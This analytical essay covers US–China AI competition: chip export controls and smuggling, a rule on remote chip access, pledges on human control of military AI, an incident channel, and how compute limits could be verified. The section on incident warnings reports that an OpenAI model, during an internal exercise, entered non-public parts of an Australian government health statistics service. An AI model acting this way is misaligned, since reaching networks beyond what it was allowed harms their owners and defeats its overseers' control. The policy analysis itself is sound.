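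Smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, so the controls have leaked badly but still have some effect. Johnson reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Megaspeed says it is investigating whether it complied with the controls. A single company buying on that scale could add a lot to China's compute, and officials may not notice for years.

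The new rule already seems to have affected the market for rented chips. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300, another Blackwell chip, has fallen by 7% since the end of October. If American companies take over this capacity, the rule will widen the gap in compute by increasing America's supply as well as reducing China's. If the controls work as supporters say, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, once the grace period has ended and if safeguards against copying hold. If they do not, efficiency or domestic chips are probably helping Chinese developers more than supporters think.

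### Have the controls made China self-sufficient?

Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. China has spent more since the controls began in October 2022. Its third national chip fund, created in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, compared with 204 billion for the second in 2019 and 139 billion for the first in 2014. But the controls made an existing policy more urgent. The first two funds came before them, and in 2015 China was already aiming to make most of its own chips.

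More spending has not yet closed the gap in output. Huawei still produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and Epoch AI expects that share to shrink if Huawei can't buy foreign memory, which the December 2024 restriction covers. Huawei did surprise American officials in August 2023 with a phone whose main chip, made in a Chinese factory, was more advanced than they had thought China could make in quantity, but it is harder to make millions of such chips cheaply.

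A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it might not otherwise win. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. But a ban on chipmaking tools and memory prevents Huawei from making enough chips for those customers. The argument that controls help China build its own industry is therefore much stronger against the ban on Nvidia's chips than against the ban on tools and memory. Beijing seems to accept the argument in the case of Nvidia's chips, since it kept out the H200 partly to protect Chinese chipmakers.

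The critics may still prove right over 10 or 15 years. Chinese engineers who can't buy foreign tools have a strong reason to invent their own, and the controls would lose most of their force if they succeeded. Whether that matters depends on how soon AI reaches a decisive stage. Someone who expects this by 2030 will accept a stronger Chinese industry in 2038 in exchange for a few years' delay. The trade is less attractive to anyone who expects slow progress.

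### What each step was answering

In a spiral, each government's hostile step provokes the other's next one. The table gives the most plausible reason for each main step.

| Date | Step | Most plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts AI chips and chipmaking tools | General concern about China's military, not a particular Chinese step |
| July 2023 | China requires licences for gallium and germanium | American and Dutch controls |
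| October 2023 | US tightens the limits | Nvidia's redesigned chips |
| 2 December 2024 | US restricts memory | Gaps in earlier controls |
| 3 December 2024 | China bans three minerals for the US | The American step the day before |
| September 2025 | US extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Evasion by blacklisted companies |
| October 2025 | China extends its rare-earth controls abroad | The American step, though China had probably prepared its own earlier |
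| January 2026 | US allows some H200 sales | The truce and Nvidia's lobbying |
| November 2026 | US restricts renting | Chinese use of data centres abroad; scandal at Nvidia |

China's limits on minerals mostly fit a spiral of retaliation, because they came soon after American measures, although those of April 2025 were a response to tariffs. The American steps fit much less well. Most tightened the controls because companies had found a way around them, which Washington would have had reason to do even if Beijing had never retaliated. When China did retaliate strongly, in 2025, the United States loosened its controls, whereas in a spiral it would be expected to tighten them.

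The remote-access rule had been in preparation for months. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to close the same gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). Well before the scandal at Nvidia, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the administration might share a draft with industry as early as September. According to *AI and spies* (2026), the scandal began on 29 October, when the New York Times reported that American officials suspected a Megaspeed executive with ties to Huang of passing information to Beijing. China denied the allegation. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the rule appeared four days later.

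Domestic politics therefore probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a specialist who had never seen such an announcement. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, was also due to lead the American side in AI talks with China.

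An American measure taken for domestic reasons can still provoke China. On the day Huang resigned, Beijing accused Washington of using the spying claims as a pretext for a technological "blockade". A rule restricting Chinese companies' access to chips four days later would have looked like confirmation, no matter who had drafted it or when. Such a measure feeds a spiral of retaliation unless Chinese leaders recognise that its causes are domestic or choose not to retaliate.

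The chip bills before Congress in December also have mainly domestic causes. Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump on export controls when Xi visited in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). After the scandal, many Republicans joined them. By then Huang had returned to Nvidia with Trump's support, and *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

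One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The administration already forbids those sales, so the act would change little at first. But it would prevent the president from offering Blackwells for rare earths, as he offered the weaker H20 in 2025. Chinese leaders would know that a president could not tighten the ban on a whim, but they would also have less to gain from restraint.

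## Can the two governments agree on limits?

Congress may soon stop the president from offering China advanced chips in a deal. The two governments can still make promises about how they build and use AI, and they have made a few since 2024. Most are one or two sentences long, and none limits how powerful a model either country may build.

### A sentence about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new.

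The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still warn a president that missiles were coming and recommend targets. A president with six minutes to respond and no other source of information would formally make the decision but would depend on the AI system's warning and advice. For other weapons, Biden and Xi called only for military AI to be developed prudently and responsibly. They set up no way to verify each other's compliance, and their statement is not legally binding.

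When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In nuclear strategy, stability usually means that neither side gains by striking first, but the agreed phrase does not refer to any weapon or set any limit. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by stability. The Americans presented the summit as a set of deals, while the Chinese presented it as a doctrine.

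Fudan University (2026) said the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for US–China talks. DigiChina was more doubtful about the new consultation channels the leaders had announced. A dedicated AI channel followed four months later.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The figures for chips and models suggest the US is not losing, but negotiators who think the other side is anxious may still hold out for more concessions.

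US and Chinese officials held a first session on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit followed, and each government published its own account of the results. The American wording below is from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

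| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese account does not use the term. The two names mean the same thing for now, but a few days later Trump ordered officials to draft a legal definition of super intelligence. If that definition covers fewer systems than the Chinese term, Beijing might consider an accident reportable when Washington does not.

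Neither account explains which incidents count or what the two governments must tell each other, and neither mentions testing, military AI or any limit on development. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

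The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In an emergency, the memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because commanders might have to respond before anyone knew that AI was involved. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) quoted Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who saw such working-level links as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relations.

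### What happened in Shenzhen

Describing American aims for the dialogue on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese priorities were somewhat different. In its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to define a major risk, settle the rules for reporting incidents and let more countries take part. People involved on the Chinese side said time had been too short in September, so they planned to take up specific problems in November.

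It is unclear whether the November session took place. The governments had still not announced a date two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that it had been held. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the promised exchange, although presidents rarely settle details such as who monitors an emergency line.

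Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The second statement is narrower because it covers only major actions. It might allow a drone to choose its own target in a small skirmish, which the first would rule out.

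Bessent's version is wider than the 2024 statement because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" by approving a list of targets in two seconds, whereas "control" suggests the power to understand the decision and refuse. Both governments included the 2024 sentence in their accounts, while this one comes from an American official's description of a conversation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

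The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is even less certain. The phrase appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's short summary, which does not list the guardrails. Neither government seems to have published a text containing the phrase. The summary also says the leaders agreed to maintain their trade truce, but according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, they left that decision to their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of what Bessent announced.

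### What each leader's position costs

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Trump has rejected global rules, which leaves American companies free to use their advantage in chips but gives up a way to restrain Chinese developers. Bessent complains about "dangerous" Chinese models that criminals use in cyberattacks, and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A shared rule on testing models before releasing their weights would address the problem more directly, but American companies would have to obey it too.

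China's foreign ministry has repeated that it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine other countries reportedly signed their own AI declaration. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokeswoman replied that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles. Countries outside the American group may find China's offer more attractive, even if a UN process would be slow.

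Xi's call for human control requires China to give up very little while it remains general, because the party wants to control AI anyway. Limits on the most advanced systems would mostly restrain the country that is ahead. If the United States has 72 units of AI compute and China has 10, a treaty that capped each at 30 would force the Americans to switch off 42 units, while China could triple its stock. If each gave up half instead, they would have 36 and 5, and China would have agreed to stay far behind.

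The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five American tons. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A limit on compute would probably lead to a similar argument over the ratio, and China could say that American chip controls had created the imbalance.

Xi would give up more by agreeing to detailed rules. A real requirement for human control would slow some of the automated weapons that China's armed forces want, and a duty to report accidents would require China to admit failures to a rival. Inspectors might also find out how many smuggled chips China has.

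### How a warning could prevent escalation

The incident channel could be useful even if neither leader changes position. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack, but China might well suspect one if an American model broke into one of its power companies.

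In that case, the American company would have to notice what its model had done and tell its government. An official would have to decide that the accident was serious enough to report, then send Beijing a list of the computers involved and the signs that Chinese engineers could use to recognise the model's activity. Someone in Beijing would have to confirm that the message was genuine and get it to the people deciding how to respond, who could compare the details with the power company's records. If they matched, those officials would have a reason to wait, and engineers in both countries could work on shutting the model out.

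A warning has to arrive before the other government decides how to respond. To use invented figures, suppose Chinese leaders will decide within 12 hours of the intrusion. If the American company takes four hours to trace the problem, its lawyers take six to approve a report, officials take three to assess it and delivery takes one, the warning arrives two hours too late. If a rule gave the lawyers only one hour, it would arrive three hours early. An international channel therefore also needs rules inside each country.

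The new channel has no published criteria for which incidents a government should report. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as reported by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for this, so one of them could mistake a technical fault for an attack. A low threshold would produce too many trivial reports, and a high one would miss early signs of something serious. One option is to report whenever an AI system enters a network in the other country without instructions from a person. This avoids the harder question of what counts as losing control of a model, which the two sides might debate for years.

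The governments have also not said who would run an incident line. Bessent's Treasury leads on the American side, and the first session was part of trade talks. Trade negotiators are used to planning meetings weeks ahead, but an incident line needs people on duty at all hours who can understand a technical report and wake a minister. If the trade talks collapse, the AI channel could collapse too.

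Nor is there a published time limit, or any consequence for missing one. Yuyuan Tantian asked for both.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled similar questions for nuclear weapons. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate one. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night, to exchange such messages. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. It took them 17 years to reach these agreements, but they had no earlier example to copy.

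Even a prompt warning does not make the accident less likely. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri, who criticizes sacrificing regulation for speed, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Calls that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing already have several emergency lines, but calls have often gone unanswered when officials needed them. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew landed on the island, and for hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Kurt Campbell, a senior American official on Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline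 to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

The equipment worked in these cases, but a Chinese official may not want to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, and answering a call can look like accepting the American account of events. Beijing also treats contact as something it can withdraw. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several kinds of military talks, and the two countries did not agree to restore them until November 2023. Many American officials think such links matter most when relations are bad, but Chinese officials have sometimes said that relations must improve first.

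An AI channel could avoid part of this problem by using written notices. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages from the start. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft taking off were going to help the ship. This message could be useful without any discussion.

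A Chinese duty officer could pass a list of affected computers to engineers while the leadership decided whether to reply. Exchanging test messages every week would also help, because officials would be less likely to see an urgent message as a political gesture. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

### What inspectors could count

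A promise to warn the other side about accidents is much easier to make than a promise to slow down. A country that slows down while its rival secretly continues could lose its lead, so each would want a way to verify that the other was keeping its word.

The more a government could gain by cheating, the more reliable the checks must be. If it would gain 20 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught, cheating benefits it on average only when the chance of detection is below 50%. If the gain rises to 180 and the loss stays at 20, cheating benefits it at any chance of detection below 90%. Two governments that believe superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage would therefore need far more reliable checks than two that expect ordinary economic gains.

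The largest data centres are the easiest things to check. An H100 chip, with its servers and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. The American and Soviet arms control agreements of 1972 also relied on satellites and other national means of observation, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The two countries did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile bases until 1987.

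Small training runs are much harder to find. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model would need only about three megawatts, which many ordinary industrial sites use. Inspectors could count chips instead, since a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and could record where each one goes. But those records would not cover chips already in China, and Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by more than 600 times the number DeepSeek used.

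Counting chips will also become harder as China makes more of its own. Inspectors at TSMC's factories in Taiwan would learn few American or Chinese secrets, but inspectors at Huawei's suppliers would see an industry that Beijing wants to protect. If export controls push China towards self-sufficiency, they will make a future agreement on chips harder to check.

Better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect, would also weaken any limit on compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a limit meant to hold ability constant would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years. The two governments would have to keep renegotiating the limit, and a government that had secretly discovered a better algorithm would know the agreed figure was too high.

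### Why inspection exposes secrets

To tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, inspectors need to know what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record evidence of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that this evidence matched a permitted training run. The inspectors could repeat parts of that run to check.

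Inspectors could check a fairly small sample of chips. If 1% of a site's chips had been used for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This holds whether the site has 30,000 chips or three million. But the method works only for sites that inspectors know about, and only if nobody has tampered with the records.

The records could reveal how a company trains its models, which is what a rival wants to know. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the general problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, a close inspection exposes many other things.

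Battleships were easy to distinguish from merchant ships, so the powers that met in Washington in 1922 could limit them. The conference also considered limiting military aircraft but gave up, largely because civilian aviation used similar machines and skills. Uranium enrichment falls in between. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but most countries have few such plants, so inspectors can monitor them without needing access to the rest of the economy.

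Limits on AI would be hard to verify, because its military and civilian uses look alike and one data centre may hold the private records of thousands of companies. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre could learn about its customers as well as its models, and where to strike it. Iraq accused UN weapons inspectors of spying in the 1990s, and the United States did use the inspections to gather intelligence. An AI inspector would face the same suspicion, especially if both countries were also preparing to sabotage each other's projects.

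A machine could do part of the inspection and report only whether a site had followed the rules. In the late 1990s, American and Russian scientists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on similar instruments for nuclear material, which could confirm that a sealed container held plutonium with certain properties without revealing a weapon's design. The United States and Russia never put the system into regular use. A version for AI would have to examine much more complicated evidence, and the United States and China would each worry that the other had rigged the machine to cheat or spy.

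### Promises that need little checking

A government benefits from keeping some promises even if its rival breaks them. The table ranks possible agreements from easiest to hardest to check.

| Promise | Why a government might keep it unwatched | What the other side would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Leaders don't want software to start a nuclear war | Very little |
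| Each warns the other about AI accidents | Silence could look like an attack | Its own networks, where it may notice an accident nobody reported |
| Neither builds very large new data centres | Little reason if its rival keeps building | Satellite images, power supply and chip deliveries |
| Neither trains a model above a set size | Some fear of losing control | Records from inside data centres |
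| People take part in every military decision | Fear of mistakes, but a faster enemy might win | Software in weapons, which a commander could change within minutes |
| AI does not carry out AI research alone | Fear of losing control | Daily work inside laboratories |

An agreement can help in two ways even if a government would do what it promises anyway. It lets the two sides settle practical matters, such as the form of a warning. It also gives officials who favour caution a public promise to cite against colleagues who want to automate a decision. These effects are modest, but they do not depend on trust or inspectors.

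Bessent puts the pledge on military AI in this group, saying it has "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for nuclear weapons but much less so for a battle between drones, where waiting for a person to decide could mean losing, and neither side could see whether the other had stopped waiting. At an international summit in Spain in February 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration affirming human responsibility for weapons that use AI. They could make the Shenzhen pledge more credible by starting with decisions that leave time for a person to think, such as whether to begin an attack, and by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese.
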